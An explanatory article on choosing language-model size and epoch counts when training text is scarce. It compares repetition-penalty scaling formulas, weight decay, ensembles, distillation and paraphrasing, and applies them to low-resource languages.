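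Both groups found that a lower learning rate in fine-tuning limits the damage. Rofin and colleagues recommend using the lowest rate that still gives good results on the fine-tuning task, and lowering the rate over a shorter period in pre-training. They didn't measure how well the models performed on new fine-tuning examples, and Springer and colleagues found that rates low enough to prevent the damage can also make the model worse at the new task. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that, on copies of OLMo-1B, moving gradually from the pre-training text to the instruction data, or mixing in some pre-training text throughout, reduced the harm from long pre-training.

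The damage also has to be weighed against the savings from a small model. When Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their models on three science tests, the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell somewhat but stayed well above the Chinchilla value. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the best over-trained model (84 million parameters) solved 66.8 per cent of questions within the inference budget, compared with 57.6 per cent for the Chinchilla-optimal model (347 million parameters).

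## Choosing model size when the text must be repeated

Over-training a small model takes a lot of new text, so a developer with a small corpus can train for longer only by repeating the text. Suppose the corpus has 250 million tokens and the developer has 5 × 10^18 FLOPs of compute available. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on one pass over the corpus would have 12.5 million parameters. Training it would take 1.9 × 10^16 FLOPs, less than half a per cent of the available compute.

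To use the rest of the compute, the developer must train a larger model, make more passes over the text, or both. By the 6ND rule, the parameter count times the number of passes is about 3.3 billion. The developer could train a model with 3.3 billion parameters for one pass, or one with 330 million for ten.

### How the value of each repeat decays

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a widely cited formula for this choice in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), based on about 400 training runs. They kept the three-term loss formula but replaced the training tokens, D, with a smaller number, the effective tokens:

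effective tokens = U × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−(k−1)/R))]

U is the number of unique tokens, k is the number of epochs, and R is a constant that sets how fast repeated text loses value. The fitted value of R is 15.4, which makes each pass worth about 6 per cent less than the one before.

| Epochs | Worth of the last pass, relative to fresh text | Total, in fresh corpora |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.97 |
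| 4 | 0.85 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 10.6 |
| 32 | 0.14 | 14.3 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 16.1 |

By this formula, a repeated corpus is equivalent to at most 1 + R, or 16.4, times its size in fresh tokens, however long the training. For a corpus of 250 million tokens, the limit is 4.1 billion fresh tokens.

Muennighoff and colleagues also compared runs that used the same compute on repeated and fresh text. The losses were nearly the same up to about four epochs. This is consistent with the formula, because four passes count as 3.7 fresh corpora and the loss changes slowly with the amount of text. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, training on 5 billion tokens four times would give a loss only about 0.01 nats higher than training on 20 billion fresh tokens. With sixteen passes over 1.25 billion tokens, the loss would be about 0.06 nats higher.

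They treated model size the same way. Parameters beyond the compute-optimal size for one pass over the corpus count for less and less, with a constant of 5.31 instead of 15.4, so the effective parameter count can't exceed 6.31 times that size. For the 250-million-token corpus, taking 12.5 million parameters as the compute-optimal size, the ceiling is about 79 million. Models with 280 million and 700 million parameters would both count as roughly 79 million.

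In this formula, extra parameters lose value much faster than extra epochs, so Muennighoff and colleagues advised developers with limited text to train smaller models for more epochs.

### A penalty for repetition

Effective tokens can stop growing but never shrink, so the formula can't describe a model that gets worse with further training. Such models are common. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compares 80 repeated runs, each with a single pass over the same text by a model of the same size. In 21 of these comparisons, the repeated run finished with the higher loss.

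Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added a separate cost for repetition. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs. They first fitted the ordinary loss formula to the single-pass runs. Then they used it to predict the longer runs as if every repeated token were fresh, and measured how far the actual loss exceeded the prediction. The excess was larger for larger models and smaller corpora. The simplest formula that describes it has one new constant, P:

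L = E + A/N^α + B/(kU)^β + P × (k − 1) × N/U

Repeated tokens still help, because they count in full in the text term, but each extra pass also adds a penalty proportional to the number of parameters per unique token. The constant of proportionality, P, was 0.023 with the usual weight decay of 0.1. This one constant explained 95 per cent of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58 per cent for the effective-token formula refitted to the same runs.

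A version with four constants fitted better still, and in it the damage grows faster than the number of repeats:

penalty = 3.27 × 10^−7 × (k − 1)^1.675 × (N/U^0.636)^1.345

Doubling the number of extra passes multiplies this penalty by 3.2, and doubling the model size multiplies it by 2.5. Doubling the corpus cuts it by about 45 per cent. The table applies the fitted constants to a 280-million-parameter model trained on 250 million unique tokens.

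| Epochs | Text term | Repetition penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 3.43 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 3.21 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 3.13 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 3.19 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 3.33 |

Each further pass helps less as the damage grows, and the loss starts to rise after about eight epochs. A plausible reason the damage accelerates is that the model mostly learns patterns that recur across the corpus in early passes, so what remains to learn is mainly detail specific to single passages. Lovelace and colleagues describe the shape of the curve but do not test its cause.

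The exponent of 1.675 may not hold elsewhere. It was 1.72 on a more heavily filtered web corpus, but only 1.04 when Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same formula to the published runs from the 2023 study. Using a different training recipe, Chai and Xiong found that the excess loss grew as (k − 1)N/U to the power 1.07. Even with a linear penalty, the loss would eventually start rising, because the gains from extra text keep shrinking. P also varies, and in the one-constant formula it was about eight times smaller on the 2023 runs, so a developer can't safely reuse a value from another study.

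### A test with 250 million tokens

A formula can fit past runs well and still lead to a poor choice of model size, so Lovelace and colleagues tested three formulas that they had fitted to their own runs. They trained the model that each formula predicted would be best for 250 million unique tokens and 5 × 10^18 FLOPs.

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity | Loss (nats) | Loss predicted by the four-constant penalty |
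|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula, counting repeats as fresh text | 280 million | 12 | 25.31 | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| Effective tokens and parameters | 500 million | 7 | 23.91 | 3.17 | 3.15 |
| Four-constant penalty | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 | 3.13 | 3.14 |

The largest model, trained for the fewest epochs, had the lowest perplexity and the best average over 19 tests of reading, reasoning and knowledge. With P at 0.023, however, the one-constant formula predicts losses of 3.20, 3.20 and 3.22, with the highest loss for this model. The formula is useful for seeing how overfitting depends on model size and the amount of text, but choosing between similar allocations requires the fuller formula.

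At 20 tokens per parameter, one pass over this corpus calls for a model of 12.5 million parameters. All three models are far larger. The best of them is 56 times that size and had about a third of a unique token per parameter. The fitted constants predict a loss of about 4.7, or a perplexity above 100, for a 12.5-million-parameter model trained for one pass. Applying the ratio to all training tokens, including repeats, gives about 200 million parameters and 16 epochs. The four-constant formula predicts a loss of 3.24 for that model, slightly higher than its prediction for the 280-million-parameter one.

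The results on 500 million unique tokens point the same way, though the gap depends on the compute.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Chinchilla formula | Effective tokens and parameters | Four-constant penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 390 million, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 550 million, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 2 × 10^19 | 700 million, 10 epochs: 20.44 | 950 million, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

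The last figure in each cell is the perplexity. A developer who followed the Chinchilla formula would have doubled the compute and ended up with a worse model. The 2.2-billion-parameter model was more than twice as large as any used to fit the formulas, so its result is a stronger test than the others.

These comparisons assume that the developer uses the whole compute budget. The four-constant formula predicts a loss of 3.13 for the 280-million-parameter model if training stops after eight epochs. That equals the loss of the best model, which has 700 million parameters, with about a third less compute. Lovelace and colleagues didn't run this case, but their other runs on the same corpus suggest that additional compute was already reducing the loss only slightly.

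| Compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 350 million | 6 | 23.38 |
| 5 × 10^18 | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 |
| 10^19 | 3 billion | 2 | 23.13 |

The recommended number of epochs falls as compute grows, because past a certain budget the formula puts all further compute into model size. Tripling the compute barely changed the perplexity. Stronger weight decay raises the point at which compute stops helping. Lovelace and colleagues used one learning rate for every model size, and tuning it for each size might have changed the gaps between models.

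### Why the two studies gave opposite advice

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues advised smaller models and more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues advise larger models and fewer epochs. The disagreement comes mostly from the constants in the part of the loss formula that does not account for repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues took these from DeepMind's measurements on the web corpus C4 and fitted only the repetition constants to their own runs, which also used C4 but with a different tokeniser, preprocessing and training code.

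Lovelace and colleagues tested the borrowed constants on the 29 runs in the 2023 study that made a single pass over the training text, where repetition can't affect the result. The borrowed constants explained 71 per cent of the variation in loss, compared with 99 per cent for constants refitted to those runs.

The correction for excess parameters had been compensating for this error. With the borrowed constants, the best value for its rate was 5.31, which sets a low limit on the benefit of model size. With the refitted constants, the best value was 3,294. At that value, a model ten times the compute-optimal size counts as almost exactly ten times as large, so the correction has practically no effect.

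If the formula discounts repeated tokens but not extra parameters, it gives larger models and fewer epochs. For a corpus of 25 billion unique tokens, the published constants gave smaller models and more epochs than the Chinchilla formula, while the refitted constants gave larger models and fewer epochs. This change doesn't affect the 2023 finding that about four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text, because that finding came from comparing training runs directly.

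### Growing the model and the epochs together

Chai and Xiong tested these formulas on a grid of 175 runs, with models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, and 1 to 16 epochs. To measure the worth of a repeated token without a fitted formula for repetition, they trained models of each size for a single pass on increasing amounts of fresh text, then found how much fresh text gave the same loss as each repeated run.

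In a separate example, a model of about 59 million parameters trained for two epochs on 25 billion unique tokens did as well as it would have after one pass over an estimated 46.2 billion fresh tokens. The second epoch was equivalent to 21.2 billion fresh tokens, or 0.85 of a fresh token for each repeated one. This ratio is imprecise because the loss curve is nearly flat there, and an error of 0.002 bits per byte could shift the ratio to as low as 0.63 or as high as 1.12.

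Across the grid, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. For models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after about four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs. Model size made little difference when the number of tokens per parameter was fixed.

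When the corpus was fixed, model size strongly affected whether repeating the text eventually raised the loss. Chai and Xiong trained eight models on the same 1 billion unique tokens. The three smallest, up to 59 million parameters, showed no clear upturn in loss even after 64 epochs, but the five larger models did.

| Parameters | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 |
| 252 million | 7.9 |
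| 511 million | 5.8 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 |

When the corpus grew with the model, at 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs for web text stayed at about four from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A developer can therefore reuse an epoch count from a small test run for a larger model only by enlarging the corpus in proportion to the parameter count.

Their grid supports a compromise between the two earlier recommendations for splitting compute. At a fixed corpus size, the best model size and the best number of epochs both grew roughly as the square root of compute. Training tokens per parameter, counting repeats, stayed between 16 and 24, close to the value for fresh text. This pattern held until the loss stopped improving, at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs with 500 million unique tokens, and at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs with 1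 billion.

Up to that point, repetition hardly changes the best split. Chai and Xiong found that a developer who treated repeats as fresh text would choose a model up to a fifth too small and lose at most 0.002 bits per byte.

Lovelace and colleagues' models kept improving well past these sizes. On 500 million unique tokens, a 700-million-parameter model trained for five epochs beat the smaller models. The results differ partly because Chai and Xiong's grid stops at 5 training tokens per parameter, while the 700-million-parameter model had only 3.6. Chai and Xiong did go below 5 in separate runs on 1 billion unique tokens. In those runs, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.70, so epochs grew more slowly than parameters, which agrees with the direction of Lovelace and colleagues' advice. Chai and Xiong also used no weight decay, which probably made their models overfit sooner.

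### How to arrange the repeats

Two runs with the same model size, corpus and number of epochs can finish with very different losses, depending on the order in which they repeat the text. Chai and Xiong compared repeating the whole corpus with training on each portion several times in a row before moving on. The second method raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. At about 4.5 bytes per token, that is 1.4 nats per token, far more than any difference between model sizes in the 250-million-token test. Shuffling the portions between epochs changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte.

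Spreading repetition over more of the text also helped slightly. Loss was 0.004 bits per byte lower when the model saw half the training text twice than when it saw a third of it four times, even though the number of repeated tokens was the same.

The kind of text matters more. Predictable text, such as computer code, can be repeated fewer times than prose before the loss starts to rise. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven kinds of text, with 200 million unique tokens of each. By 16 epochs, the loss on code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books hadn't risen.

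A developer can also randomly vary how the tokeniser splits words on each pass, so that the model gets different tokens for the same text. In 45-million-parameter models, this lowered the loss by 0.022 bits per byte at 8 epochs and 0.154 at 16. It raised the loss at 4 epochs or fewer, so it is useful only when the text will be repeated many times.

### Paraphrasing the corpus

Rewriting the text changes it much more than re-tokenising does. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared repetition with paraphrasing on models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. They had a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrite each document up to 16 times in different formats, including questions, tables and FAQs. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay at two model sizes and searched near those settings at the other sizes.

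They used the same decay formula as the 2023 study, with one change. The constant R, which is also the ceiling on the extra fresh text a corpus can be worth, now depends on the model size and on the unique tokens per parameter:

R = K × (U/N)^ρ × N^σ

For repetition, ln K is 10.93, ρ is −0.42 and σ is −0.41. For paraphrasing, the values are 30.50, −1.52 and −1.30. All the exponents are negative, so R falls as models grow and as text becomes more plentiful, and it falls much faster for paraphrases. The table shows results at 20 unique tokens per parameter. The worth columns are averages over three repeats or three paraphrases of each document.

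| Parameters | Ceiling from repeats (extra corpora) | Ceiling from paraphrases (extra corpora) | Worth of a repeated token | Worth of a paraphrased token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 35 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 100 million | 8 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

At this ratio, paraphrasing is clearly better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and clearly worse above about 190 million. Qin and colleagues recommend paraphrasing for models up to about 600 million parameters when there are fewer than 20 unique tokens per parameter. They expect it to be ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more, but they are extrapolating from models less than a tenth of that size.

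They also extrapolate that four epochs is right only for models with about 3 billion parameters and about 20 unique tokens per parameter, and that smaller models should make more passes. At that ratio, the fitted constants imply that a 100-million-parameter model needs about 19 extra passes to get 90 per cent of the possible benefit of repetition, and a 600-million-parameter model about 9.

Part of the paraphrases' value may come from outside text, because the model that wrote them had been trained on a much larger corpus. Qin and colleagues also excluded the computation used to generate the paraphrases from the training budget. They did not measure other synthetic text, such as documents a model writes from scratch, so the values for paraphrases may not apply to it.

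In Qin and colleagues' fit, repeated tokens are worth less when a model has more unique tokens per parameter, but Chai and Xiong found that they are worth more. Chai and Xiong attribute the difference partly to method. Qin and colleagues inferred each token's worth from a fitted loss formula, and where the loss curve is flat, small errors in the formula cause large errors in the inferred worth. When Chai and Xiong applied the same method to their own runs, the trend disappeared. The studies also differed in weight decay, which Qin and colleagues tuned to as high as 1.6.

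The conflict matters most for small corpora. For a 700-million-parameter model on 250 million tokens, Qin and colleagues' constants put the ceiling at about 20 extra corpora, so further passes would keep helping for a long time. By contrast, Lovelace and colleagues' four-constant formula predicts that the same model, trained with ordinary weight decay, would overfit after four or five epochs.

Qin and colleagues' formula is also not accurate enough for choosing between similar allocations. When they fitted it to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the losses of models with 60 million to 600 million, the typical error was about 8 per cent. At a loss of 3 nats, that is 0.24 nats, more than twice the gap between the best and worst models in the 250-million-token test.

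## Whether a larger model can do worse on the same text

A developer with a small corpus often has enough compute to train every model size until it stops improving. Even then, extra parameters might raise the loss on new text.

### The classical expectation and double descent

Statisticians have long expected error on new data to fall as a model grows and then to rise as it begins to overfit.

Linear regression shows how. Suppose there are 100 noisy examples, the inputs are random, and the program picks the N weights that fit best. If several sets of weights fit equally well, it takes the smallest ones. Noise in the examples then adds the following to the average squared error on new data, in multiples of the noise variance:

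- N/(99 − N), for N below 99
- 100/(N − 101), for N above 101

| Weights (N) | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With about 100 weights, the program has almost no freedom left after fitting the examples, and it needs huge weights to pass through every noisy point. With 1,000 weights, countless solutions fit perfectly, and the smallest of them has fairly modest weights. As the number of weights grows, test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again, a pattern known as double descent. In *Deep Double Descent* (2020), Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern in neural networks for image recognition and translation, with the peak near the size at which a network can just fit its training set.

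Regularisation lowers the peak because it penalises the huge weights that cause it. For some kinds of regression, theorists have proved that error falls steadily as the model grows if the developer tunes the penalty at every size. This is plausible because a large model with its extra weights at zero is the same as a small one. But weight decay shrinks useful and useless weights alike, so this argument doesn't settle the question for language models, and experiments are needed.

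### A test with 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues trained models of four sizes on the same 200 million tokens of web text. They first kept weight decay at the usual 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each size. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had a higher final loss than the 600-million-parameter one. Going from the smallest model to the largest, an increase of about ten times, lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats.

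They then tuned weight decay too. The best values were 8 to 32 times the usual one, and the models could train for twice as many epochs before overfitting. The epoch counts for the usual decay come from the conference version of Kim and colleagues' paper.

| Parameters | Best epochs, decay 0.1 | Best weight decay | Best epochs, tuned decay | Loss from fitted formula, tuned decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
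| 150 million | 8 | 0.8 | 16 | 3.78 |
| 300 million | 8 | 1.6 | 16 | 3.60 |
| 600 million | 4 | 3.2 | 8 | 3.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 3.2 | 8 | 3.47 |

With tuned decay, the loss fell at every step. The formula is

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions. The exponent is almost 1, so doubling the model roughly halves its distance from 3.43, which is the predicted loss of an infinitely large model. The best loss at the usual decay was 3.75. By Kim and colleagues' estimate, the usual recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to reach 3.43. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which they actually trained, the figure is 2.09.

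A formula with three fitted constants will pass close to almost any four points, so the exact limit is less reliable than the downward trend. Repeating the fit with three random seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02.

Xu and colleagues found the same trend on 100 million tokens of web text. They tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs separately for each of five model sizes. The 1.4-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss than the 257-million-parameter one (3.35 against 3.42), even though it had 14 parameters for every unique token, 280 times the Chinchilla proportion.

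Stopping training early can also prevent much of the harm. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained 18 models of 11 million to 680 million parameters on 100 million tokens for 40 epochs, without weight decay. They compared the models' losses at each model's best point in training, which came after 21 epochs for the smallest model and 6 for the largest. Larger models generally did slightly better. Shape also mattered. Of two models with about 170 million parameters, the one with 24 narrow layers had a loss 0.06 nats lower than the one with 6 wide layers.

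Neither group saw a peak followed by a second fall. Kim and colleagues' results at the usual weight decay end with a rise, so a second fall might appear beyond 1.4 billion parameters. Whether it does makes little difference to a developer who can tune the decay.

### The price of strong weight decay

Strong weight decay makes a model worse if it sees its text only once. Lovelace and colleagues trained the same grid of models with weight decay at 0.1 and at 1.0, with all other settings unchanged. In a single pass, loss was higher with weight decay at 1.0 at every compute budget. From their fitted constants, the difference is 0.12 nats for a 100-million-parameter model trained on 2 billion fresh tokens.

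The advantage reverses when the text is repeated. In the simplest version of their formula, the stronger setting lowers the repetition constant P from 0.023 to 0.007, or by about 70 per cent. It therefore does better once a developer has enough compute to repeat the text many times or to train a large model on it. The formula puts the crossover at about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOPs for 250 million unique tokens and about 10^19 for 500 million.

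Lovelace and colleagues then used the formula to choose a model for each setting and trained it. The last two columns give each model's size, number of training epochs and perplexity.

| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10^18 | 350 million, 6 epochs: 23.4 | 350 million, 6 epochs: 22.9 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 22.9 | 550 million, 6 epochs: 21.7 |
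| 250 million | 10^19 | 3 billion, 2 epochs: 23.1 | 1 billion, 6 epochs: 20.3 |
| 500 million | 10^19 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 18.5 | 830 million, 4 epochs: 18.8 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10^19 | 5 billion, 2 epochs: 18.2 | 2.5 billion, 4 epochs: 16.6 |

On 250 million tokens, tripling the compute lowered the loss by 0.12 nats at a decay of 1.0 but barely helped at 0.1. A machine sustaining 10^15 operations a second reaches the crossover for that corpus in less than an hour, so almost anyone training on so little text will be past it.

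The best weight decay is higher when there is more compute or less text. Lovelace and colleagues also tried values of 0.5 and 3.0, and each increase reduced the damage from repetition but raised the single-pass loss. Kim and colleagues also tuned the learning rate for each model size, which may be one reason the two groups' best values differ.

### Why studies disagree about size

Some researchers report that larger models overfit sooner and do worse, while others report that larger models always help. Most of the disagreement comes from what they hold fixed as the model grows. The table shows the loss predicted from Lovelace and colleagues' fitted constants on 250 million unique tokens under three rules. The numbers in brackets are the best epoch counts, up to the 16 Lovelace and colleagues tested.

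| Parameters | 8 epochs, decay 0.1 | Best epochs, decay 0.1 | Best epochs, decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.26 | 3.21 (14) | 3.28 (16) |
| 280 million | 3.13 | 3.13 (8) | 3.10 (13) |
| 700 million | 3.29 | 3.13 (4) | 3.04 (7) |
| 1.13 billion | 3.63 | 3.16 (3) | 3.04 (5) |

If every model makes eight passes over the text, the largest does far worse than the others. Most of this harm disappears if each model stops at its best epoch count, and the loss is then nearly flat from 280 million parameters upwards. With stronger weight decay, the loss falls until about 700 million parameters and then levels off. For each value of weight decay, there seems to be a model size beyond which growth stops helping, and raising the decay increases that size. A developer who raises the decay along with the model size, as Kim and colleagues did, may therefore never reach that size.

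The formula also overestimates the harm at the top of the range. For the 3-billion-parameter model trained at a decay of 0.1, it predicts a loss of 3.22, but the measured loss was 3.14, about the same as for the 700-million-parameter model.

The amount of text matters as much as the settings, because the damage from repetition depends on parameters per unique token. In one experiment, Chai and Xiong trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, so the corpus grew with the model. Half of each model's training tokens came from a subset that it saw eight times. On web text, repetition did a third less damage to a model with 1.2 billion parameters than to one with 45 million.

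Without weight decay, Chai and Xiong put the limit at about 164 million parameters for a fixed corpus of 500 million tokens, but Yang and colleagues' models, also trained without it, kept improving up to 680 million parameters on 100 million tokens. The results probably differ because Chai and Xiong's grid left out models with fewer than 5 training tokens per parameter, and the 680-million-parameter model reached its best loss with less than one. Chai and Xiong add that, with strong weight decay and ensembles, the loss can keep falling as models grow.

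### Several models instead of one larger one

A developer with compute to spare can also train several models on the same text and average their scores for each possible next token. Such a group is called an ensemble. Let S be one model's average squared error, and X the average product of two models' errors on the same input. Squaring the average error of m models gives m products of an error with itself and m(m − 1) products of errors from different models, all divided by m². The ensemble's squared error is therefore

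X + (S − X)/m

Averaging m models leaves the mistakes they share from learning the same text, but shrinks the mistakes peculiar to each model in proportion to 1/m. If one model's error, S, is 1 and the shared part, X, is 0.6, averaging four models gives an error of 0.7 and averaging a hundred gives 0.604. Language-model loss isn't squared error, but Kim and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both found that the part of the loss that averaging can remove shrinks at close to the same rate.

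In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a single 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.57. Ensembles of these models approached 3.34 as they gained members, and three members were enough to beat 3.43, the predicted limit for one model of any size. An ensemble of two also did better than one 600-million-parameter model.

The best settings for a member of an ensemble differ from the best settings for a model used alone. With more epochs and weaker weight decay, the limit fell to 3.27. Each member overfits more, but the members overfit in different ways, so averaging removes much of the damage. Kim and colleagues report losses of 3.37 for four members and 3.32 for eight, which fit a 1/m curve with a limit of 3.27. The curve implies a loss of about 3.67 for a single member, clearly worse than the 3.57 of a model tuned for use alone.

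Yang and colleagues saw larger gains from ensembling without weight decay. An ensemble of four 85-million-parameter models had a loss 0.16 nats lower than a single 340-million-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens. Across six model sizes, ensembles of four had losses 0.12 to 0.20 nats lower than single models and reached their lowest loss after more epochs. The gap was probably wider because the large single models had no protection from overfitting except early stopping.

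Kim and colleagues got their lowest estimate, 3.17, by combining both methods, and they based on it their claim that good methods can be worth 5.17 times as much text. The estimate is for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models. They reached it by extending fitted curves to their limits and then fitting another curve to those limits. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, was worth 3.75 times as much text. It also answered 9 per cent more questions correctly, on average over three tests, than the best model trained at the usual weight decay.

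Ensembles can help with specialised text too. Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a general model from Meta, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests. One model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the same collection, with the original developers' settings, averaged 39.2 per cent. Strong weight decay didn't help here, so its benefit for models trained from scratch may not extend to models already trained on a lot of text.

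### Compressing the gain into a small model

An ensemble of eight models needs eight times the compute of a single model for every answer. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a better one, avoids most of that extra compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without any prompt, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model trained on the original text alone and 3.32 for the ensemble. It kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's gain at an eighth of the size, and its loss was lower than the predicted limit for a single model of any size trained directly.

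Even a single 300-million-parameter model can serve as the teacher. A student of the same size, trained on the teacher's output and the original text, reached a loss of about 3.43. This is surprising because the teacher was trained only on the same corpus, and other researchers have found that models can degrade when they train on model output. Kim and colleagues credit the real text in the mixture with preventing this. They also cite a theory that two separately trained networks learn different useful features of the same data, so the student combines its own features with its teacher's.

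These results make it harder to say what size is too large. The 300-million-parameter student performs better than a directly trained 1.4-billion-parameter model, but the developer had to train 2.4 billion parameters to get it.

### A forecast of quadrillion-parameter models

Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) at Q Labs extend these findings to far larger scales in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*. They describe a formula that adds a term for the gain from ensembles to Lovelace and colleagues' repetition formula. They also tried several learning rates and weight decays for each combination of model size, corpus and epochs, located the best pair with a fitted curve, and then fitted power laws to the best values. Weight decay has to rise steeply with both model size and epochs. If it does, more compute on a fixed corpus should go into larger models, more epochs and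 more ensemble members, and the loss keeps falling.

They get some of the models in their ensemble from the same training run. In the second half of a run, they raise and lower the learning rate in one-epoch cycles and save a copy of the model each time the rate reaches its lowest point. Averaging the copies' predictions lowers the loss without extra training compute, but each copy adds to the compute needed for each answer.

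For a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 250 billion parameters. At 10^29 FLOPs, Vegesna and colleagues' formula gives about 7,000 times as many, or roughly 1.75 quadrillion across all members of the ensemble. This total probably counts the saved copies separately. If all these parameters were distinct, one pass over the corpus would take 5 × 10^28 FLOPs, so the budget would cover fewer than two passes, yet the models are supposed to make several.

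The forecast goes very far beyond the evidence. One of the fits Vegesna and colleagues show uses 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the corpus in the forecast. Training a billion-parameter model for twenty passes over those tokens takes 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, and the forecast's 10^29 is more than ten billion times that. They tested their rules for the training settings at 16 times the compute of the fitted runs, where the loss was within 0.01 nats of the best they could find. That is good evidence for a developer whose next run is ten times larger than the last, but very weak evidence about a run ten billion times larger.

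They also argue from the human brain, which has about 100 trillion synapses and learns from about 200 million words, which is about 500,000 synapses per word. The comparison treats a synapse as a parameter and ignores everything people learn without language, so it can't show how large a language model should be.

### Harmless isn't the same as worthwhile

Nobody who tuned weight decay for each model size found that a larger model did worse, at least up to about 14 parameters per unique token, the highest ratio Xu and colleagues tested. But the gains soon become small. By Kim and colleagues' formula, going from 1.4 billion to 14 billion parameters on 200 million tokens would lower the loss by 0.03 nats. The larger model would take ten times the compute to train for the same number of epochs, and ten times the compute for every answer.

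More text is worth far more. Xu and colleagues fitted a formula in which the benefit of model size depends on the amount of text. For an infinitely large model it gives

L = 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125

with U in billions of unique tokens. On 100 million tokens this is 3.31, only 0.04 below the loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model they trained. Doubling the text to 200 million tokens lowers the limit to 3.06. Yang and colleagues' measurements point the same way. They fitted a floor of 1.25 nats to their results, and ten times as many parameters reduced the loss above it by about 5 per cent, while ten times as much text reduced it by about 32 per cent.

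Other ways of using compute can also beat a larger model. Three 300-million-parameter models with Kim and colleagues' single-model settings take about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOPs to train, 30 per cent more than one model with 1.4 billion parameters. Together they have a third fewer parameters in total and a loss of about 3.42, against about 3.47 for the larger model. Xu and colleagues also trained models to predict the next token with random parts of the passage hidden, in addition to the usual training. At 100 million unique tokens, this lowered the loss by 0.006 nats for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. On the larger corpora, it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, but it requires an extra pass through the model at every training step.

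Tuning also adds to the compute a large model needs. The steady improvement depends on finding the right weight decay, learning rate and epoch count at each size, and a badly tuned large model can do worse than a small one. Suppose the search takes 30 runs. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model on 200 million tokens, that would take four to five days on a machine sustaining 10^15 operations a second, which is practical for most developers. With both the corpus and the model ten times larger, the same search would take more than a year on that machine. A developer in that position would do better to tune small models and extrapolate the trend, as Vegesna and colleagues did.

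## Model size for languages with little text

*Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that for most of the world's languages, all publicly available text fits into 1 gigabyte. That is about 200 million tokens, roughly the size of the small English corpora in the experiments above. A developer who knows only the Chinchilla rule would divide the number of tokens by 20 and train a model with that many parameters for one pass over the text.

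| Unique tokens | Parameters at 20 to 1 | Training compute (FLOPs) | Time at 10^15 operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.5 million | 7.5 × 10^14 | Under 1 second |
| 250 million | 12.5 million | 1.9 × 10^16 | 19 seconds |
| 1 billion | 50 million | 3 × 10^17 | 5 minutes |

The compute-optimal rule assumes that compute is scarce and text is plentiful. For languages with little text, the text runs out while nearly all the compute is still unused. In Lovelace and colleagues' first test on 250 million tokens, the best model was 56 times larger than the size given by the rule.

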